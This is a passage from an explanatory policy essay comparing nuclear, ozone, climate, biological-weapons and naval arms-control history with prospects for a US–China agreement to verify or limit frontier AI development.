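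American and Chinese experts who met through a long-running dialogue asked for much less in September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposes that only humans be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants a ban on letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons, and a military hotline for AI incidents. The article mentions no inspection agency, and neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

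Inspectors could do little to check most of these measures. A country that keeps a person in charge of its weapons may have no way to prove it to a rival. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two countries could otherwise use the phrase for different practices. A hotline needs no inspectors, but it works only if both sides answer, and Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023.

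Researchers close to the talks don't expect inspections soon. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* suggests regular contact between the two governments' technical experts, and describes even agreed red lines as unrealistic in the next phase. Tsinghua CISS, the Chinese partner in the dialogue, says nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for the two sides to share much information about them in the near term.

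Joint research could reduce some of the distrust, because a government is more likely to accept a tool that its own experts helped design and tried to break. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop such tools together and turn broad goals into checkable claims. The work would also be useful to people who doubt that AI should slow down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't sure that slowing down would do more good than harm, but still want the United States to speed up verification research so that the option exists.

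Governments could begin with an agreement that needs less inspection than a pause. War on the Rocks considers one in which the United States and China would announce large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, with no limit on the size of the runs. A state that broke this agreement would gain some element of surprise, but its rival would still be training its own models, so cheating would be less tempting than under a pause. The leading country would have little reason to sign if it expected surprise to bring a lasting advantage.

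## What nuclear control achieved and where it failed

In 1946, American officials tried to avoid the problem of inspection by proposing that an international body own the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. The plan failed within a year, but governments made smaller agreements over the following decades, and some of these have lasted. Pessimists about AI governance tend to cite the failed plan, while optimists tend to cite the smaller agreements.

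### The plans of 1946

In December 1945 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain agreed to create a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The US State Department then asked a committee to prepare a proposal. Dean Acheson, the department's second most senior official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, led the committee. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led its technical advisers.

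The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 concluded that inspection alone could not provide security. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help to make a bomb. This would simplify the inspectors' job, because anyone else mining uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever the uranium was for. Countries could still run power stations on fuel from the authority. The authority would also do its own research, since people who only enforced rules might fall behind and miss new dangers. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country could seize them all if the system collapsed.

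President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the years 1944 to 1951, Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the committee. The plan he presented in June had several important changes:

- No member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules.
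- Punishment would be swift and certain, and might include an atomic attack.
- Private companies would do most of the mining and refining, under licence or inspection.
- The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States revealed anything comparable.

Under both versions, the United States would keep its bombs until the last stage.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

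Each side wanted the other to give up its main advantage first. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, which were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch's plan would have made it disclose information about both at the start, after which the United States could have abandoned the plan and kept the information. Soviet officials also feared that inspectors would find targets for a preventive attack, and that the United States would in practice control any UN body.

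Much of the public argument was about the veto, which was probably the least important issue. Acheson thought it irrelevant because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, without a vote. But Baruch had told the American public so often that the veto issue was essential that he had little room to compromise.

By the middle of 1946 the US government had largely stopped hoping for an agreement, and both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world's stockpile grew from fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

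### Whether the plan could have worked

Zaidi and Dafoe find that a frightening new technology can bring radical ideas into official policy surprisingly quickly. Within a year of Hiroshima, the US government had formally proposed giving up its atomic monopoly to an international body. The bomb's destructiveness helped, and so did the recent war, which had convinced many people that ordinary politics had failed. Governments were already building new institutions such as the UN, and the scientists who had made the bomb lobbied for international control.

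But many of the plan's supporters were not strongly committed to it. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, set up the committee partly to keep atomic policy in his own department. Baruch preferred no deal to one that required real concessions. Others expected the talks to fail and wanted the Soviet Union to take the blame. Truman lost interest once he decided that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. Anyone who judged the chances of international control by how many officials supported it early in 1946 would therefore have overestimated them. Counting the lawmakers and company heads who now endorse limits on AI could be misleading for the same reason.

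Secrecy also led officials to overestimate how long their lead would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build one. His confidence came partly from a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he couldn't mention, so few people could question his reasoning. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. Officials who expected the American monopoly to last 20 years had much less reason to trade it away than if they had expected it to last four.

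Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning several causes were each probably enough to produce it. After August 1945, Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and he opposed foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the project. Many American officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. Soviet leaders would have seen any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to the Soviet Union's survival, a conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe.

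A more tactful negotiator than Baruch might have removed one obstacle to agreement, but when a failure has several sufficient causes, fixing one of them achieves little. For example, a plan that faces four independent obstacles, each with a 50 per cent chance of stopping it, has about a 6 per cent chance of success. Removing one obstacle raises this only to 12.5 per cent.

Oppenheimer blamed the United States more. In *The Race to Nonproliferation*, Summerscales (2026) quotes him calling Baruch's plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Oppenheimer agreed that Soviet refusal was an essential part of the explanation, but thought Washington should have dealt directly with Soviet leaders instead of working through the UN. Summerscales adds that the Soviet Union was cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal report before Baruch changed it.

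Baruch's version was almost certain to fail. The committee's gentler version would probably have failed too, given what historians know about Stalin, though they have far fewer Soviet records than American ones. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, much greater fear of an arms race, or two sides of roughly equal strength. Equal strength would have made it easier to find terms that required both sides to give up the same amount.

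Even a signed agreement might not have lasted, because two of the committee's technical assumptions were wrong. The committee thought uranium was rare enough for one body to control, but by the 1950s prospectors had found plenty. It also hoped the authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in other material to make it hard to use in a bomb, but this doesn't work reliably. The authority would have had to change its methods within about ten years. An AI agency might have to do the same if developers learned to train dangerous models with far fewer chips.

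The case is strong evidence that distrust can defeat a plan both sides have good reason to want. It is weaker evidence that every such plan will fail, because it is a single case and much of the outcome depended on one dictator.

### Smaller agreements, one at a time

President Eisenhower revived part of the idea in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953. He proposed that the United States share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. The speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957. The IAEA inspects nuclear material but does not own it, so it is much weaker than the authority the committee had wanted. The sharing also did some harm. Summerscales notes that some countries that received peaceful assistance, including India and Pakistan, later built weapons. An AI agency that offered its members access to advanced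 models would have to watch for similar misuse.

The agreements that followed took anything from eight months to nine years.

| Agreement | Start | Concluded | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | December 1953 | July 1957 | 3½ years |
| Hotline between Washington and Moscow | October 1962 | June 1963 | 8 months |
| Partial ban on nuclear tests | October 1958 | August 1963 | Nearly 5 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | December 1961 | July 1968 | 6½ years |
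| First limits on missiles and missile defences | November 1969 | May 1972 | 2½ years |
| Ban on intermediate-range missiles | November 1981 | December 1987 | 6 years |
| START I, which cut long-range weapons | June 1982 | July 1991 | 9 years |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | 11 months |

The hotline and the test ban support Leicht's view that crises produce agreements. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war, and slow communication between them made it worse. They set up the hotline within eight months and signed the test ban two months later. But diplomats had been working on a test ban since 1958, so they had drafts ready when leaders became willing. New START's negotiators also moved quickly because they could reuse definitions and inspection methods from START I.

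The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the broadest of these agreements. It recognises five countries as nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promised to work towards disarmament and to share civilian nuclear technology. The other members promised never to build nuclear weapons and to admit IAEA inspectors. Argentina called this "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*.

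The superpowers found it much easier to restrain other countries than themselves. In 1972 they froze the number of their missile launchers but not the number of warheads, and then fitted several warheads to each missile. They used satellites to check compliance with the 1972 limits because Moscow still refused to admit inspectors. Moscow accepted regular inspections of missile sites only in 1987.

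The world had well over 50,000 nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s. The United States and Russia, which own most of today's weapons, have a little more than 5,000 each. START I and related treaties set out how to make cuts and let each side check the other's, but the Cold War was ending at the same time, and both governments had less use for the weapons. The treaties probably made the cuts faster and safer without being their main cause.

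New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 missiles and bombers to carry them. It expired on 5 February 2026. Russia offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but says it got no reply, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* explains that Washington didn't want to limit itself while China was building more weapons. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded two days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August.

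The NPT, the IAEA and the partial test ban remain. A few Cold War agreements on avoiding accidental war also remain, including one from 1971. But no treaty now limits the size of the American and Russian arsenals.

When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks but did not agree to any limits. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that China, which has just over 600 warheads, wants the United States and Russia to make deep cuts before it accepts a ceiling. McGuire expects China to object to limits on AI for much the same reason.

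The three leaders also repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 declaration that nobody can win a nuclear war. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the original declaration with helping to prepare the way for the treaties of 1987 and 1991. But the five recognised nuclear powers had already repeated it in January 2022, and no new limits followed. Gorbachev's willingness to make concessions probably mattered far more to the earlier treaties than the declaration did.

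### How many countries would have built the bomb anyway

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Four had them at the time, and nine have them today: the five recognised powers, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and three former Soviet republics, including Ukraine under the Budapest Memorandum, gave up the weapons they had inherited.

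The difference between the 25 nuclear states Kennedy warned of and the nine that exist doesn't measure what the NPT achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and describing what might happen without one, so he had reason to stress the worst case. He may also have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb.

Researchers have tried to isolate the treaty's effect with statistics. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that six of 13 such studies found that NPT members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. All these results are fragile because few countries have ever tried to build a bomb. Bomb programmes are also secret, so researchers disagree about when some of them began and ended.

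Countries also choose whether to join, and a government that never wanted a bomb loses nothing by signing. Members would therefore build fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared members with similar non-members. The estimated annual chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. Over ten years at those rates, about half of these non-members would start a programme, compared with 11 per cent of members.

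Hidden motives could still explain the gap, but only if they were much more common among non-members than members. Suppose the treaty has no effect, and that each year 10 per cent of the governments that secretly want a bomb start a programme, against 0.5 per cent of the rest. To produce roughly Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures, about 65 per cent of non-members would have to want a bomb and only 7 per cent of members, even after the researchers had matched the two groups on everything they could measure. This is possible because governments hide such wishes, but it is a large difference for the researchers to have missed. Fuhrmann and Lupu's checks also suggest that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that anyone will ever settle the question.

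Other factors may also explain why so few countries built the bomb. Japan, West Germany and South Korea relied on American protection, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop work that could have led to weapons. But alliances don't explain why neutral Sweden gave up its programme. Cost deterred some governments; the American wartime project cost about $48 billion in 2011 money. Yet Pakistan and North Korea built bombs, while many richer countries with the necessary technology didn't try. A bomb programme can also make a country less safe by provoking its neighbours to start their own or to attack first, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

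The treaty probably worked partly through these other causes. A government is more willing to go without a bomb if inspectors can reassure it about its neighbours, and an ally can apply pressure earlier if inspectors report something suspicious. If so, it makes little sense to credit only the treaty or only the alliances with preventing proliferation. An AI treaty would also need help from alliances, trade and export controls, so it would be a mistake to judge its prospects from its text alone.

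Inspections have had serious failures too. Iraq was an NPT member when it ran a secret bomb programme in the 1980s, and inspectors missed it because they visited only the sites Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered how far the programme had got. In 1997 the IAEA adopted stronger inspection powers, but each country has to agree to them separately.

### What North Korea shows

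North Korea is the only country to have left the NPT, as CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes. The country joined in December 1985 and tested its first bomb in October 2006, almost 21 years later.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1985 | Joins the NPT, under Soviet pressure |
| 1992 | Admits inspectors, who find that its account of its plutonium doesn't add up |
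| March 1993 | Announces that it will leave, then suspends the decision |
| October 1994 | Agrees with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and reactors |
| Late 2002 | The deal collapses after the United States accuses it of secretly enriching uranium |
| January 2003 | Leaves the NPT |
| October 2006 | Tests a bomb |

Sceptics point to North Korea, a poor and isolated state that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, cheated, left and got its bomb. It faced sanctions, but no great power was willing to go to war to stop it, partly because its artillery could have devastated Seoul. If the world couldn't stop North Korea, it seems unlikely to stop a superpower from building strong AI.

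Optimists can reply that inspectors caught North Korea's false accounting within months, and that the 1994 deal kept its plutonium plant shut for eight years. North Korea also had to announce its withdrawal more than three years before its first test. No other member has withdrawn from the treaty.

The treaty doesn't account for all 21 years, because North Korea was poor and would have needed many of them anyway. The eight-year freeze is the best estimate of what diplomacy gained, and even that is too high if the secret enrichment work brought the bomb closer. Still, eight years would be an enormous delay in AI. But the delay ended in permanent failure, which is the most awkward fact for advocates of an AI treaty. The world has so far survived nine nuclear powers, but if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, one country like North Korea would be enough to cause that.

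### How far the comparison applies to AI

Many researchers have looked to nuclear history for lessons about AI, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 of their works. The researchers usually justify the comparison by pointing out that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, and could cause a catastrophe. But they find large differences between the two, several of which Zaidi and Dafoe also list.

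| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops it | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| What inspectors can count | Uranium, plutonium, missiles | Chips, but not algorithms or copied models |
| Evidence of the danger | Two destroyed cities | Forecasts, tests and much smaller incidents |
| Civilian value | Electricity and medicine | Uses across the whole economy |
| Value of a further lead | Small once a state can retaliate | No obvious limit |

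The last difference may be the hardest to overcome. A country that can already destroy its rival after being attacked gains little from another thousand warheads, so it can give them up without losing much. Nobody has found a similar point at which more capable AI stops being useful. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the superpowers agreed on the NPT only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what would make AI stable.

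In some ways, AI looks easier to control than the bomb did in 1946. The United States then had a monopoly and the Soviet Union had nothing to trade except its secrets, whereas Chinese AI companies are now only months behind American ones. That is closer to the equal strength that Zaidi and Dafoe thought might have made a bargain possible. The United States and China also know far more about each other's work than Washington and Moscow did under Stalin. Verification may be manageable too. According to Hatz, Baker argued in a 2023 study that AI inspections could become no harder than nuclear ones if they concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

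Hatz doesn't think the differences make the comparison useless. Researchers also use nuclear history to learn what to avoid, such as a plan that locks in one country's lead, and to show that governments have seriously considered bold proposals before. These are good reasons to study the history, but using the success rate of nuclear treaties to predict the success of an AI treaty still requires the cases to be alike.

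Like the Iran deal, the NPT could serve as a model for keeping dangerous AI from other countries. Those countries would probably object as Argentina did, and with more reason, because they would be giving up a technology that much of their economies might depend on. The agreement would also be harder to keep, because a thief can copy a stolen model but not stolen plutonium.

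## What other treaties achieved, and how to use them as a guide

Nuclear treaties are a very small share of international treaties. More than 250,000 exist, according to Poirier and Hoffman in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The first systematic attempt to measure their effects suggests that most did not do what their drafters wanted. If most had, a treaty on AI would be a fairly ordinary undertaking.

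### The overall record

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, searched 24,096 records for studies that measured a treaty's effects. They found 224 such studies and could combine the results of 82, which contained 199 estimates covering 53 treaties. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security, the researchers did not detect the intended effects.

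Some treaties were followed by worse outcomes. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child tended to have more child labour afterwards, perhaps because repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them. One of the largest falls in child labour was associated with a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT).

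The researchers also compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. They counted a treaty as having enforcement if a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific penalty. This fits the prisoner's dilemma, in which inspectors deter nobody unless cheating leads to a penalty. An agency that could monitor every AI data centre but not act on violations would resemble the designs that showed no effect.

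Negotiations among a few countries did better than those among many, possibly because each extra country wants some provision weakened. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier, who worked on the study, says the more effective negotiations involved fewer than about five countries. That is mildly encouraging for an AI agreement that starts with the United States and China.

However, the study included only treaties with more than two members. It therefore left out the arms agreements between Washington and Moscow, which are among the closest precedents for a deal between Washington and Beijing.

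Its statistics could also miss real effects. To compare very different outcomes, the researchers converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a treaty cuts some harm by 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2. Then z is 2.5, above the threshold of about 2 that most researchers use to call an effect significant. With a quarter as much data, the standard error would double and z would fall to 1.25, so the same effect would not count as significant. This problem is especially likely with security treaties, since few countries start wars or build bombs.

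The finding about enforcement could mislead too. Hoffman and colleagues judged only two of the 82 studies to be at serious risk of bias, but governments decide which treaties get penalties, and they may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply. Their study gives good reason to doubt that a large UN treaty without penalties would restrain AI developers, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a small agreement with penalties would.

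### What a good compliance record can hide

Many scholars of international law are more optimistic, because countries seem to keep most of their treaty promises even when nobody threatens them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but doubt that it proves much about cooperation.

They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. Both districts' orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so they mostly end up with treaties that are easy to keep.

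This is the selection problem, and it makes compliance a poor measure of success. Downs and colleagues prefer to judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose 95 per cent of members comply with a treaty, but 90 per cent would have behaved the same way anyway, so the treaty has changed the behaviour of 5 per cent. If 60 per cent comply with another treaty, but only 10 per cent would have done so anyway, it has changed the behaviour of 50 per cent, despite its lower compliance rate.

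Deep treaties need heavier penalties because countries gain more by cheating on them. In an example from the same article, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty, and they punish a breach by going back to those tariffs for a time. Both are fairly patient, with a discount factor of 0.95. Two rounds of punishment are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, but even permanent punishment can't protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

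Trade policy fits this pattern. Under the GATT, a country could veto a ruling against itself, and members used sanctions only once. When governments agreed on deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), where retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects.

However, in a 2005 article summarised in PoliSciData's *New View on Treaty Effects*, Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins argue that treaties constrain the states that join as well as attracting those already likely to comply.

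An AI treaty could easily have perfect compliance and no depth. For example, governments could cap training runs at a size that no company plans to reach for five years, and every company would obey without slowing down.

### Ozone and the climate

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the best-known success. It phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Manufacturers used CFCs mainly in refrigerators, air conditioners and industry. Every country has joined the treaty, and members have ended over 99 per cent of the production and use of the chemicals it controls, according to Connected to India's *WMO finds ozone layer remains on track to recovery in the coming decades*.

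The ozone layer is recovering slowly. According to a 2022 assessment cited in Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*, it should return to its 1980 state by 2040 over most of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports newer research suggesting that emissions from chemicals used as industrial raw materials, along with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

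Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, attributes much of the treaty's success to a trade ban. Members could not trade CFCs, or products that contained them, with non-members. As more countries joined, the market left to non-members shrank. If, for example, staying out saves a country 3 but costs it 10 times the share of world trade that members control, joining becomes the better choice once that share exceeds 30 per cent. If members also pay 2 towards the newcomer's costs, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

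In 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create a fund to cover poorer countries' costs, and rich countries had put in $2.27 billion by July 2007. Poorer countries also got more time, but had to reach the same final limits. India had planned to expand its use of CFCs and at first refused to join. It signed in 1992, after losing potential trade and being promised payments, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

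Substitutes made all of this easier. DuPont, the largest American producer, no longer made much money from CFCs because its patents had expired, and it had already researched replacements. But Stephen Andersen, who worked on the problem at the US Environmental Protection Agency, recalls that companies had almost no alternatives to show and opposed the treaty until the day governments signed it. Afterwards they found more alternatives than they had expected, so the treaty seems to have helped create the substitutes that made it work.

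The early protocol may have been shallow. Most of the first cuts in emissions came before countries ratified it, and Downs and colleagues quote a 1994 article in which Barrett doubted that it had achieved much beyond what countries would have done alone. Barrett's later, more favourable view is compatible with this, because members started with a modest treaty and made it much stricter, amending or adjusting it seven times by 1998.

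The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which was meant to limit greenhouse gases, went much worse. It required industrial countries to cut their emissions over 2008 to 2012 by an average of about 5 per cent, in most cases from 1990 levels. The United States never ratified it. China, India and other developing countries joined but accepted no limits, and Russia's limit was so high that the country had spare permits to sell. Canada ratified, but its emissions were about 30 per cent above its target in 2005, and in 2011 it announced that it would leave. Barrett calculated that global emissions would have kept rising even if every country had joined and complied.

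The Kyoto Protocol shows why a treaty's penalty may deter nobody. A country that emitted 100 tonnes more than its limit had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country had to consent to its limit for that period, so it could insist on one 130 tonnes looser and lose nothing. It could also refuse to join the next round, or exceed its limit again.

A dispute over steel shows how a better penalty works. The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the WTO ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs just before the European ones took effect. The EU could impose the penalty itself and had good reason to do so.

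Barrett concludes that a climate treaty has to simultaneously attract members, make them comply and require large changes. Improving one of these often weakens another. After the United States rejected Kyoto, for example, Canada and Japan demanded easier terms before they would ratify.

An AI treaty would face the same conflict, but its members could copy part of the Montreal Protocol's solution by refusing to sell advanced chips to outsiders. This would put pressure on most countries, though much less on the United States and China, which would have to lead the coalition.

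Not everyone thinks penalties made the difference. Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States supported the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol because of what it expected each to cost and achieve. Political scientist Jessica Green, in an interview with Inside Climate News, blames lobbying by fossil fuel companies for the slow progress on climate change. On either view, AI looks more like fossil fuels than CFCs, because leading AI companies stand to lose a great deal from a cap and have no replacement to sell that would earn as much.

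Voluntary pledges are a weaker alternative. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets countries set their own targets and review one another's progress. Before governments signed it, Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested the idea in a game where players avoided a "catastrophe" only if they put enough poker chips into a shared pot. Players who reviewed one another pledged more than players who didn't, but contributed barely more. AI companies could likewise promise to slow down together but do little to follow through.

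### Germ weapons and battleships

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. More than 180 states have joined, but the treaty has no inspectors to check that they comply. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

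The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that passed for a civilian drug business while developing weapons from anthrax, plague and other diseases. Tens of thousands of people worked on the wider programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

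Members later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would probably miss cheating and could expose commercial and defence secrets, which is the conflict Coe and Vaynman describe.

The convention probably strengthened the stigma against germ weapons. But the United States had given up its own in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because they had little military use. This selection problem makes it hard to tell how much restraint the convention caused. Even small improvements are difficult now. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that governments could clarify existing law, including the convention, to support a duty to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but predicts that they will struggle to agree.

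Battleships were much harder to hide. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to scrap many of their largest warships and, with a few exceptions, build no more for ten years. For every 5 tons of these ships the United States and Britain could each keep, Japan could keep 3, and France and Italy about 1.7 each. The treaty stopped an expensive race, and a second treaty in 1930 extended the halt to the end of 1936.

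Some of the competition moved to cruisers. The 1922 treaty limited their size but not their number, so navies built many large ones until the 1930 treaty limited the number too. A cap on one stage of AI training could similarly shift effort to another stage. Kaplan warned that limits on pretraining would lead to more reinforcement learning.

Countries also cheated. Downs and colleagues report that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each about 20 per cent larger than announced. They also cite the battleship *Yamato*, a poor example because Japan started building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics made it reluctant to act on those it suspected.

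Japan resented its smaller share and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The building halt lasted about 14 years. A halt that long would be very valuable for AI if researchers used it to make the technology safe, but of little use if everyone simply resumed the race afterwards.

### Moratoria and technologies nobody built

Scientists sometimes stop work without a treaty. In July 1974, a group led by the biologist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Biologists seem to have complied. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

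The pause lasted about seven months. It involved a fairly small number of researchers who expected to return to work soon, and few companies had money at stake. It is a good precedent for a short pause while experts write rules, but not for a long halt to an industry worth trillions of dollars.

The restraint on human cloning has lasted longer. After Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, many countries banned cloning to produce babies. The UN tried to write a treaty but settled for a non-binding declaration in 2005, because members disagreed about cloning embryos for research. Nobody is known to have produced a cloned baby. But few people want one, cloning often harms the cloned animals, and a country gains no power by allowing it.

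Even strong disapproval may not stop a determined individual. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, has studied technologies that people could have built but didn't, for example in the essay *Paths Untaken* (2022). These cases are easy to overlook because unbuilt technologies leave little evidence, so anyone who looks only at famous inventions will underestimate how common restraint is.

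But people abandon many technologies because they aren't worth having. The United States spent about 15 years and $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. Long-range missiles could do the job better. The cancellation is evidence that a government can drop a prestigious project, but not that it will drop one it thinks it needs.

### How AI compares

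The table compares AI with these cases. The entries are rough judgements of each case at about the time people tried to restrain it.

| | Military value | Commercial value | Main actors | Visibility of cheating | Substitutes | Agreement on the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ozone-destroying chemicals** | Low | Moderate | A few producers, many users | Fairly high | Good, once companies looked | High |
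| **Greenhouse gases** | Indirect | Enormous | Every large economy | High | Expensive in 1997 | Moderate |
| **Germ weapons** | Limited | None as weapons | A few states | Very low | Other weapons | High |
| **Battleships** | High | Low | Five navies | High for numbers, lower for size | Cruisers, submarines, aircraft | High on cost |
| **Human cloning** | None | Low | Many laboratories | Low | Other fertility treatment | High |
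| **Frontier AI** | High | Enormous | Two states and their companies | High for large data centres, low for research | Existing and narrower models | Low |

The biggest obstacle to governing AI is that it is very valuable to both armies and businesses. The Montreal Protocol restricted chemicals that armies could do without, and the naval treaty limited warships, which had no commercial use. People also agree less about the harm from AI than they did about the harm in the other cases. But very few states and companies can build frontier AI, and large data centres are easier to find than biological laboratories.

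*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper, is much bleaker. It compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight points, including verification, entry barriers and substitutes, and ranks AI worst on all eight.

The comparison counts some things more than once. Strategic value, the mixture of civilian and military uses, and the "convergence" of economic and military motives are three of the eight points, but they largely reflect the same real obstacle, which is AI's value to both businesses and armies.

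Dasdan also describes AI as unobservable because it is software, but later accepts that specialised chips are easier to detect. Dasdan calls the barriers to entry low, but puts the cost of frontier development at hundreds of millions of dollars. The paper counts biological arms control as a success, then cites a scholar who found the convention largely ineffective. Because the cases compared supposedly all succeeded, they also can't show which features separate success from failure.

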